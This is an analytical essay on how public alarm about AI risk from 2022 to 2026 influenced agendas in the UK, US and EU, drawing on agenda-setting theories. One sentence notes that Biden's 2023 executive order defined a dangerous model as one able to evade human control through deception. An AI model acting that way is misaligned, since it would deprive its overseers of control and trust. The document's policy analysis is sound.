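# How public discourse on AI risk has shaped policy agendas

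## What does it mean for public discourse to shape a policy agenda?

Public discourse on AI risk is the open argument about what harm artificial intelligence could do and what governments should do about it. It takes place in newspapers, on social media, and in open letters, opinion polls, protests and legislative hearings. The harms in dispute range from biased software and lost jobs to catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties, very large damage or loss of human control over AI systems. Researchers had argued about these harms for decades, mostly with one another. The argument spread beyond them after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of 2023 presidents and prime ministers were making speeches about it.

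A policy agenda is the set of problems that a government is actively working on at a given time, and agenda-setting is the process by which some problems get onto it while others stay off. Governments have far more problems than they have time to address. Similarly, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue in *Multiple streams analysis* that policymakers consider very few of an almost unlimited supply of solutions. The claim that alarm about AI "shaped policy" can therefore refer to very different amounts of influence. It could mean that officials began to work on AI at all, that they chose one remedy over another, or that a company now faces a fine it did not face before.

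Much of the dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because these models keep changing, lawmakers mostly use proxies to identify them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Lawmakers use computing power because it is easier to measure than danger, but a fixed threshold can go out of date quickly.

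### Attention, opinion and salience

Attention is how much people discuss an issue, opinion is which side they take, and salience is how much the issue matters to them when they vote or judge a government. "The public cares about AI" could refer to any of these, and much confusion comes from not saying which.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) summarises the classic finding of the media scholars Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw that the press influences what people think about much more than what they conclude.

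Opinion and salience can separate for years. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern*, a research institute's review of a decade of American polls, found that pollution had largely vanished from people's answers when pollsters asked them to name the biggest problems. Support for environmental protection had held up all the same. Attention and salience separate too. In 2005 American news was full of the dispute over withdrawing life support from Terri Schiavo, yet Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, judge that most Americans thought it unimportant as a national issue. (Their vocabulary runs the other way: they call a much-discussed issue "salient" and keep "important" for one that weighs with the public.)

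Elected politicians risk losing votes over an issue when it is salient. A legislator can defy a majority of 80 percent at little risk if hardly anyone in that majority bases their vote on the issue. Complex subjects with low salience tend to produce what the political scientist William Gormley called "board room politics", where officials and industry insiders settle matters among themselves. There, elite opinion (the views of scientists, company heads, donors and others with direct access to decision-makers) can count for much more than mass opinion (the views of the general public).

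A frame is a way of describing an issue that stresses one aspect of it. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, searched roughly 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 for three frames. About 926,000 treated AI as a matter of innovation and economic growth, 243,000 as a matter of ethics and social harm, and 190,000 as a contest between nations, above all with China. Frames are linked to different policies. People who talk about innovation tend to want research funding and training, while people who talk about ethics are more likely to want regulation. Frames also affect whose expertise seems relevant. Security officials seem more relevant to a contest with China than to a biased hiring tool. Schiff's data end before warnings about AI safety became a common frame in their own right.

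### From discourse to rule

Public argument can lead to an enforceable rule in five steps: people pay attention to a problem, officials put it on their agenda, someone drafts a proposal, an authorized body enacts it, and a regulator or court enforces it. The influence of public argument can stop at any step. A senator may hold a hearing and draft nothing, a bill may die in committee, and a law may provide no staff for its regulator. The steps do not always come in this order, because specialists often draft proposals years before anyone else is interested.

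Some evidence suggests that the US government's speeches, hearings and bills match public priorities more closely than its executive orders and statutes do. Since the 1940s, Gallup has asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the nation. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues compared the yearly share of people who named each policy topic with the government's activity on it over roughly half a century. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the average correlation was 0.37 for the president's State of the Union speeches, 0.32 for congressional hearings, 0.30 for bills introduced, 0.14 for executive orders and 0.13 for statutes.

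Their explanation is institutional friction, since one member can introduce a bill but a statute needs the approval of both chambers and usually the president. The correlation also varied by topic, averaging 0.51 for energy and 0.02 for science and technology across all types of activity. The second figure gives little reason to expect that worry about AI will turn into law by itself. On the topics that Americans ranked highest, such as the economy, energy and health, even statutes followed public priorities to a statistically significant degree, so enough salience can apparently overcome friction. These are correlations, though, and part of the match for speeches may come from presidents influencing what the public worries about.

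The last two steps depend on which instrument a government chooses.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Legal force | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | Several governments together | None in court | Governments lose interest |
| Company pledge | Firms, often at a government's request | Voluntary, though a firm that misleads customers about its conduct may break consumer law | The firm changes its policy |
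| Executive order | The US president | Directs federal agencies; reaches companies only through powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president | A later president revokes it |
| Agency rule | A regulator, under powers from a statute | Binds the companies it covers | The agency rewrites it, or a court strikes it down |
| Statute | A legislature | Binds everyone it covers | The legislature repeals it, or a court strikes it down |

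A rule is binding law if a court or regulator can enforce it. This normally includes statutes, agency rules, and EU regulations such as the AI Act, which apply directly in the member states. The type of instrument is only a rough guide to strictness, since a statute may require nothing more than publishing a document.

### Kingdon: ready-made solutions and short windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments often notice a problem and then do nothing about it. He described three processes, which he called streams, that run side by side, each at its own speed. In the problem stream, conditions and events compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. The politics stream includes elections, party majorities, interest-group pressure and the national mood. Major change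 becomes possible during a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a workable proposal and political willingness coincide.

Attention can shift to a new problem within days, but a serious proposal takes years of what Kingdon called softening, in which specialists revise it until it looks technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to politicians. Attention has usually moved on before anyone can draft a proposal from scratch. Kingdon therefore gave a large role to policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time and money in a favoured solution and "lie in wait in and around government" until a suitable problem turns up.

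A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, such as an accident or scandal, that draws attention to a problem and sometimes opens a policy window. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reports disaster-policy scholar Thomas Birkland's finding that the effect depends on whether the public already had some interest, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the moment.

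Kingdon's account implies that governments will respond to a surge of concern like that of 2023 by adopting proposals that already exist. The European Commission had published its draft AI Act in 2021, so European legislators had a text to amend, while the US Congress had nothing comparable so far along. Signé describes a later refinement that matters for the American case, a model by Nicole Herweg and colleagues with two windows. An agenda window produces a proposal, and in a later decision window vetoes and party numbers determine whether it passes. In Øvald's revision of that model, the first window yields only a commitment to act. On that view, one should expect a successful surge to produce a year of speeches and promises, which are little guide to whether a law will follow.

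In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who use the framework themselves, count 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022 and accept the criticism that researchers share its vocabulary but not its definitions. If an analyst identifies an open policy window only because a law passed, the framework can't be proved wrong. It is more useful when an analyst can say beforehand which proposals are ready and who has the votes.

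### Baumgartner and Jones: long quiet, sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why most policies barely change from year to year while a few change enormously. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) presents their theory of punctuated equilibrium, which attributes both patterns to the limits of attention. Congress and the president can handle only a few issues at once, so they leave the rest to small communities of specialists in committees, agencies and interest groups. When a single interest dominates such a community, Baumgartner and Jones call it a policy monopoly. A monopoly requires an institution with the power to decide and a favourable policy image, which is a simple public understanding of what the subject is about. American civilian nuclear power once had both. The public associated it with economic progress and technical expertise, and the monopoly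 began to collapse when opponents led the public to associate it with danger and environmental damage.

Baumgartner and Jones's *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* compares the quiet periods to a thermostat. Pressure in one direction provokes pressure in the other, so policy stays roughly where it was. During a burst, the process is more like a bandwagon. Leaders talk about an issue because voters seem worried, which makes voters worry more, and politicians who had ignored the issue now want to be involved. Their group's standard example is crime policy in the late 1960s. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings rose together, Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

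Campaigners who lose at one institution with authority over an issue can try another. For example, much of the action against the American tobacco industry began with the legal theories of Mississippi's attorney general, which other states then copied.

The theory implies that any particular surge of attention is unlikely to change policy much. Specialists usually absorb it and policy moves a little, but occasionally the change is large. Federal budgets from 1947 to 2003 fit that pattern, with a great many tiny annual changes, few moderate ones, and more huge ones than a bell curve would predict. An issue has to reach the agenda of Congress or the president before a large change can happen, but reaching it does not guarantee one. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot predict when a given issue will see such a change. An observer of AI policy can check whether the dominant image of AI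 shifted from growth to danger, and whether decisions moved to venues where the industry had less influence. It's debatable how well the idea of a policy monopoly fits AI in 2023, since the United States had no dedicated AI regulator for anyone to capture. The innovation frame and the officials who worked within it are probably the nearest equivalent.

### Downs: the cycle of alarm and boredom

The oldest of these theories, and the most pessimistic about public attention, comes from the economist Anthony Downs. His *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) argued that most American domestic issues pass through five stages. In the first, a bad condition exists but alarms only experts and interest groups. In the second, a dramatic series of events suddenly alarms the public, who are also confident that society can fix the problem soon. In the third, people learn what a solution would cost and that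 the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. In the fourth, interest declines as some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and suppress the thought, and the rest get bored, while a newer issue draws their attention away. In the fifth, the issue gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs thought an issue was likely to follow this course if most people do not suffer from it directly, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting in itself or no longer is. AI risk in 2023 met the first two conditions fairly well. The third is doubtful, because AI companies keep releasing new products that people want to talk about, and these releases could restart the cycle in a way that smog never did.

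So Downs would expect the alarm of 2023 to fade with the problem largely unsolved. But he also thought that agencies and programmes created at the peak almost always survive it, and that the issue keeps more attention than it had before. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this on 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could compare both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards than before. Part of that difference may reflect the growth of the federal government over the same period rather than public alarm, but the finding is still evidence against the idea that activity on an issue falls back to its earlier level after the peak.

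These accounts differ on why attention falls. For Downs, people become discouraged when they learn how much a solution would cost. For Baumgartner and Jones, top officials can deal with only a few issues at once, and another issue takes the first one's place. Kingdon would look first for a change in the national mood or in government. The remedies therefore differ too. Cheaper proposals would help in Downs's account but would do very little in Kingdon's if a party that opposes them has just won.

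### Dates from ChatGPT to December 2026

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful AI models.
- **October–November 2023:** President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI, and the United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
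- **March–September 2024:** The European Parliament passes the AI Act, which enters into force in August; in September California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety.
- **January–February 2025:** President Donald Trump revokes Biden's order, and France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **July–September 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and California enacts SB 53, its law on frontier models.
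- **December 2025:** Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws, and New York's governor signs the RAISE Act on frontier models.
- **2026:** Concern about AI risk returns to high politics, and in November Americans elect the Congress that takes office in January 2027.

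## Did the surge of concern in 2023 move governments?

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next day, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) put the number of signatories at more than 350. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

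By early November the White House had obtained safety pledges from the leading AI companies, President Biden had signed an executive order, and 28 countries had sent representatives to a summit at Bletchley Park. ChatGPT came out before the letters, and an official could have become worried just by using it, so the timing alone doesn't show that the letters caused these actions. Better evidence would be an official who cited the letters as a reason, a participant's account of a decision, or a plan that changed direction soon after the letters appeared. There is a fair amount of such evidence for Britain and the European Parliament, but surprisingly little for the White House.

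### The summit at Bletchley Park

Until the spring of 2023, British governments treated catastrophic risk as a side issue. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes their long preference for leaving AI to existing regulators. A House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and judged that the real risks were "far more mundane". The 2021 national AI strategy proposed some future work on catastrophic risks in a section at the end. A July 2022 policy paper asked regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones, and a March 2023 white paper kept to the same "pro-innovation" line.

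In April 2023, the technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times warning that a corporate race towards "God-like" AI could, at worst, destroy the human race. Two months later, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth*, the UK government chose him to lead its new taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It gave the taskforce an initial £100 million and had him report directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary.

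On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), which the UK government published the same day, lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. When the Statement came out, Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). Days later, on a visit to Washington, he announced the summit.

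TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) has the most vivid account of the May meeting. Two people with knowledge of it said Sunak surprised the visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the meeting took place six days before the Statement appeared, which casts doubt on what would otherwise be the most direct link on record. Sunak may have known of the Statement in advance, or the sources may have merged two conversations.

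Sunak's own explanation is firmer evidence. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (26 October 2023), he read out the Statement and said that when so many developers of the technology warn of such risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". Politicians do pick reasons that sound good in public, but Sunak also told the audience that some experts think the danger will never arise and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it, so he was hardly trying to exploit public panic.

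Other people involved gave different reasons for the summit. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for it, attributed its timing to the pace of investment when he appeared before Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee six days after it closed (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He said that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, that companies were preparing models with 10 to 100 times that investment for 2024, and that no one could predict what those models would be able to do. Joe White, the UK's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that Sunak chose to focus on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in forums such as the G7. The same article, *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), also reported a less flattering view, that an unpopular prime minister was courting technology companies and looking for a post-Brexit role.

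Dragoş Tudorache, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, told the same outlet that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after the March letter. Before then, he said, "everyone was asleep at the wheel" in Britain. He was defending the EU's approach against a rival's, so his account deserves some skepticism. But Sanchez Graells (2023), a legal scholar with no such stake, similarly wrote in June that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action.

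These explanations can all be partly true. A wish for British leadership explains why a summit appealed to Sunak. The Lords committee had already proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019, but to discuss the ethical use of AI. The letters are a plausible reason the 2023 summit concentrated on catastrophe instead. It's hard to separate their influence from that of private advice, though, since some of the people who signed the Statement also had access to Downing Street. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

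At the summit on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments also commissioned a scientific report under Bengio and planned two further summits. Separately, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. Out-Law News lists ten countries and the EU, but not China, as parties to that agreement. Clifford said the organisers had always planned to discuss testing only among like-minded countries, partly because Chinese and Western AI companies do not serve each other's markets.

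How much this amounts to depends on the standard used. Clifford told MPs that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda, which they clearly did. *Taking control* (2023), a set of proposals for reducing extinction risk published shortly before the summit, set a higher standard. Even an "adequate" outcome required the governments to acknowledge a risk of extinction, agree in principle to limit the scaling-up of models, and require developers to prove that very advanced systems were safe. The declaration contains none of these.

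### Hearings, pledges and an executive order in Washington

Congress paid attention early. On 16 May, two weeks before the Statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. In September the two senators who had led the hearing, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline for a law that would create a licensing body. The Senate never voted on such a law. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that Altman called regulation "essential" at the hearing but was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later.

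Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI between September and December. The guests at the first included Altman, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, along with union and civil rights leaders. Schumer said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. The question was so general that agreeing did not commit the companies to any specific rule. The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024, which left the drafting of most legislation to Senate committees. Congress put AI on its agenda in 2023 but did not enact a law on frontier models.

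The White House could act without a vote, and on 21 July it announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, to share information about risks and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. The best account of what led up to it is an Associated Press report by Josh Boak and Matt O'Brien, carried by Fortune (2023). Biden thought government had been late to deal with the risks of social media, and told staff, "We can't move at a normal government pace". According to Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and of his dog, and had heard software imitate a person's voice from a three-second sample. The possibility of such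 fakes led Biden to prioritise labelling AI content, and he also worried that criminals could phone older people in a relative's voice. Neither the pause letter nor the Statement appears in the account.

Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said that the president "saw plenty more to worry about" in it. Many outlets then credited the film with producing the executive order. In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, Drezner argues that the anecdote was incidental and that the fakes seem to have affected Biden more. The dates support his argument. Fortune (2023) noted that the film premiered on 12 July, after Biden had already discussed AI with civil society groups in San Francisco in June.

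Unions and civil rights organisations also helped shape the order. They were allies whom a Democratic president could not easily ignore, and they pressed the White House to deal with harms that were already happening. Their influence shows in the order's aims, which included civil rights, consumer protection and support for workers, as well as American leadership in AI. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (2024) counts 150 separate actions that the order directed federal agencies to take.

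The part of the order aimed at frontier models was smaller but had more force. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make developers report their safety test results to the government. This duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that California later used. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception. That idea came from the debate that produced the two letters, so someone involved in the drafting was evidently familiar with it. This is much weaker evidence than Sunak's speech, and the influence could just as easily have come through specialist advisers as through the public argument.

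### What was already under way

Several policies that people now associate with the alarm of 2023 began before it.

| Date | Measure | Legal force | What happened to it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission's draft AI Act | Binding once enacted | Parliament added duties for foundation models |
| October 2022 | The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles covering matters such as discrimination and privacy | None | The executive order dealt with many of the same harms |
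| October 2022 | US export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Binding | The Commerce Department tightened them in October |
| January 2023 | The AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Voluntary | The order built on it and gave NIST new tasks |

The export controls were the toughest American measure on AI of the period. The Commerce Department issued them several weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the public alarm of 2023 can't have caused them. The department justified them mainly by citing China's military use of computing.

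Given the Blueprint and the NIST framework, Biden would probably have issued some order on AI anyway. Officials had spent years on discrimination, privacy and the government's own use of algorithms, and a law passed before he took office had required NIST to write its framework. The reporting duty for very large models and the American AI safety institute seem less likely without the events of 2023, because neither earlier document proposed them. This suggests that something in late 2022 or 2023 made the difference, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 might have been enough without any letters.

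The counterfactual is a bit clearer for Britain. The government had created its taskforce by April, before the Statement, and would presumably have kept it. But the March white paper suggests that the government was heading for light-touch guidance on the uses of AI, with no international summit on losing control of the technology.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by what people use them for. Software that screens job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk, while a spam filter had almost no obligations. A model that can screen applicants, write poems and write code does not fit this scheme well. National governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT was released. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) dates their common position to December 2022, days after the release, but they had negotiated the text over the preceding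 months. It included a section on general-purpose AI and left the actual requirements for the Commission to specify later.

ChatGPT caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant changes in the EU's AI Act, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They wrote that they shared some of the pause letter's concerns and agreed with its core message that the subject needed political attention, but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They committed to writing rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" into the act, and called on US President Joe Biden and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to convene a global summit.

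The signatories included Tudorache and Brando Benifei, the two members in charge of the bill, and negotiators from several party groups, so they were in a position to keep this promise. Parliament adopted its version of the bill in June. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes it as the only draft at that stage with detailed rules for foundation models. It would have required developers to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and register them in an EU database.

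This is the strongest evidence of a link between the pause letter and a binding rule, but two details weaken it. The members gave the spread of powerful AI as their first reason and mentioned the letter second. Tudorache and Benifei had also circulated draft obligations for general-purpose AI in mid-March, about a week before the letter came out. Tudorache told Fox News that the call for a pause was "unnecessarily alarmist". The letter seems to have given these legislators political cover, and perhaps urgency, for work they were starting because of ChatGPT.

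Commission President von der Leyen's endorsement of the warnings came later and matters less for the AI Act. In her *2023 State of the Union Address*, on 13 September, she quoted the Statement on AI Risk word for word, and a few days earlier she had told G20 leaders that "even the makers and inventors of AI" were asking for regulation. However, she traced the AI Act to a promise in her own 2019 political programme, and by September the Parliament had already voted for its rules on foundation models. Her new proposal in the address, made alongside the quotation, was an international panel of scientists on AI, modelled on the one for climate change.

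The new duties were nearly dropped from the act in November. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Under their plan, described in Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), developers would publish model cards, which describe a model's capabilities and limits, and a governance body could check them. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU might add them later if developers broke the code. The three governments argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI, which was also the logic of the Commission's original draft.

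This was a serious argument, since a rule on models also applies to developers whose products do no harm. But the governments also had an industrial motive. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies building foundation models, and both were lobbying against strict rules for such models. Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, said that Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". In late November, a group of AI experts warned the German government that a weakened act would be a historic failure.

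In December, negotiators agreed on a two-level compromise. Every general-purpose model would be subject to some documentation requirements, and models with systemic risk would also be subject to special obligations, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes.

The three governments got part of what they wanted, because companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Unlike the code in the joint paper, this one is backed by a statute and fines.

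### Fast, new and mostly voluntary

Outside the EU, governments responded with the quickest tools available. Sunak held his summit five months after announcing it. Biden's order gave agencies 90 to 365 days to complete their tasks, with the earliest deadlines for safety and security.

The most lasting result was probably a new kind of institution. The UK government turned Hogarth's taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. The United States used the summit to announce its own institute, and Fortune (2023) reported that some British commentators thought this overshadowed Sunak's. The American institute became part of NIST and had roughly a tenth of the British one's budget.

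Neither had the power to demand a model from a company. TIME reports that in the summer of 2023 British officials tried to work out what the companies' promise of "early or priority access" entitled them to. The officials asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused. The government dropped the request after finding that it could run the tests it wanted through a chat interface, and the companies agreed not to log them. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their launch. No government had had such access in 2022. But the institute often kept its results private, and outsiders could not tell whether companies had acted on them.

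The executive order was binding where it required reports from developers, but it was easy to undo. The Trump administration replaced it with one on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, as *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) recounts.

No government imposed the pause, although *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites about 60 percent support for it. Neither the United States nor Britain required a licence to train a frontier model. During the summit, Britain's AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said the government planned no AI legislation for the coming session of Parliament (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). Sunak argued that governments had to understand the models before they could write sensible laws about them. Tudorache thought it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it".

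The AI Now Institute makes a different complaint, that talk of existential risk drew attention away from current harms and from enforcing existing laws. This is plausible for the British summit, which gave extreme risks the most prominence, though its agenda also included bias and misinformation. The complaint fits the American order poorly, because much of the text concerned workers, consumers and civil rights.

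The EU agreed on an AI statute in 2023 and the United States did not, largely because the EU already had a bill to amend, which fits Kingdon's point about ready-made proposals. American senators still had no comparable bill when Schumer's last forum ended in December.

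## Why did political interest in frontier AI safety fall after 2023, and what revived it?

Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to end Biden's other measures on advanced models, as Klare recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026). But interest had returned by the summer of 2026, when the same administration was asking companies for early access to new models and had forced one company to withdraw two of them.

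### From "safety" to "action" to "impact"

Interest in safety faded earlier at the international summits than in Washington, and more gradually. The hosts of the Seoul summit in May 2024 left "safety" out of the title and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. The meeting still dealt with catastrophic risk, and sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to publish the level of risk at which they would refuse to develop or release a model. France called the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and used it largely to attract investment. India called the February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and concentrated on development and wider access to the technology.

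At the Paris summit, US Vice President J. D. Vance told other governments that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush their competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's declaration, which about 60 countries, including China, accepted. Britain's refusal doesn't necessarily show a loss of interest in safety, because British officials complained that the text was vague about governance and avoided the hard questions about national security, which is close to the opposite of Vance's objection.

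Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Goldman notes in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026) that the American institute's first director had already left shortly after Trump's inauguration.

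Both institutes kept testing frontier models under their new names. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, quoted in The Week's *AI*, called the British institute "the best-funded AI vetting agency in the world". Both institutes fit Downs's expectation that agencies created at a peak of alarm will outlast it. The new names are therefore weaker evidence of a decline in political interest than the revocation, which removed a legal duty.

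The Labour Party won Britain's July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the promise in vaguer words in that month's King's Speech. Ministers then postponed the frontier AI bill several times and had still not published it by the end of 2025, so the companies' agreement at Bletchley to submit models for testing remained voluntary.

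### Why interest fell

Voters still wanted AI regulated in 2025, so a loss of public support does not explain politicians' declining interest. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 percent of likely American voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. A Navigator Research poll that December found net support of 48 points for more regulation. These polls measure opinion, though, and the issue may have mattered little to the people who answered. Also in December, Trump signed an order against state AI rules, and Fortune (2025) described the electorate as largely unheard.

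There are at least five candidate explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| A change of government | A sharp break when new leaders take office, and little change where leaders stay |
| Rivalry with China | Cooling after a Chinese advance, and no revival while the rivalry lasts |
| Industry lobbying | Proposals that weaken after company heads reach decision-makers, even if officials and voters support them |
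| No visible danger | A revival soon after a frightening event, under the same leaders |
| Normal decay of attention | A gradual decline in many countries, whoever governs |

A change of government explains the American break very well. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's "dangerous" order, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and he did so within hours of taking office. A Democratic successor would very probably have kept it. A change of government explains less about France, which had settled on the word "action" for its summit before the American election, or Britain, where voters had replaced the Conservatives with a party that promised more regulation of frontier AI. American pressure may explain Britain's shift, because ministers had good reasons not to annoy Washington. The timing of the institute's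 new name is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Trump had announced the decision in 2024, so R1 can't have caused it, but it probably strengthened the argument for leaving American developers alone. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for "global dominance" and called for dismantling regulatory barriers, according to Klare. But interest in safety returned in 2026 while the race continued, so rivalry with China seems to affect which rules an administration will accept more than whether it pays attention to the risks.

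Lobbying is harder to date because it never stops. Companies also lobbied in 2023, when governments were moving towards rules, but in 2025 their allies were better placed. Trump made David Sacks, a venture capitalist who opposed regulation, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Whether Sacks's influence counts as lobbying or as part of the change of government is hard to say, since Trump presumably appointed him because they agreed. According to The Week, Tina Nguyen of The Verge argues that Sacks's departure from the post in March 2026 helped bring about the later reversal.

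The remaining explanations are a gradual decay of interest and the lack of a visible danger. Decay fits the summits, where safety moved down the agenda over two years under three different hosts. Monthly counts of news stories and parliamentary speeches in each country would be a better test than summit titles. If those counts were already falling through 2024, Trump's revocation completed a decline that had begun without him.

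The return of interest in 2026 helps test these explanations, because the president and the Chinese rival were the same as before. Sacks had left, but the main change was that officials could now see a danger for themselves. The most likely explanation is that the new administration made interest fall suddenly in the United States, and that the lack of anything frightening to point to let politicians both there and in Britain drop the issue with little political risk.

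### Mythos and the June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld it from the public and gave access to selected firms, including Apple and Google, so they could fix their software first. GZERO Media reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell hastily gathered finance leaders three days after the announcement to discuss the threat.

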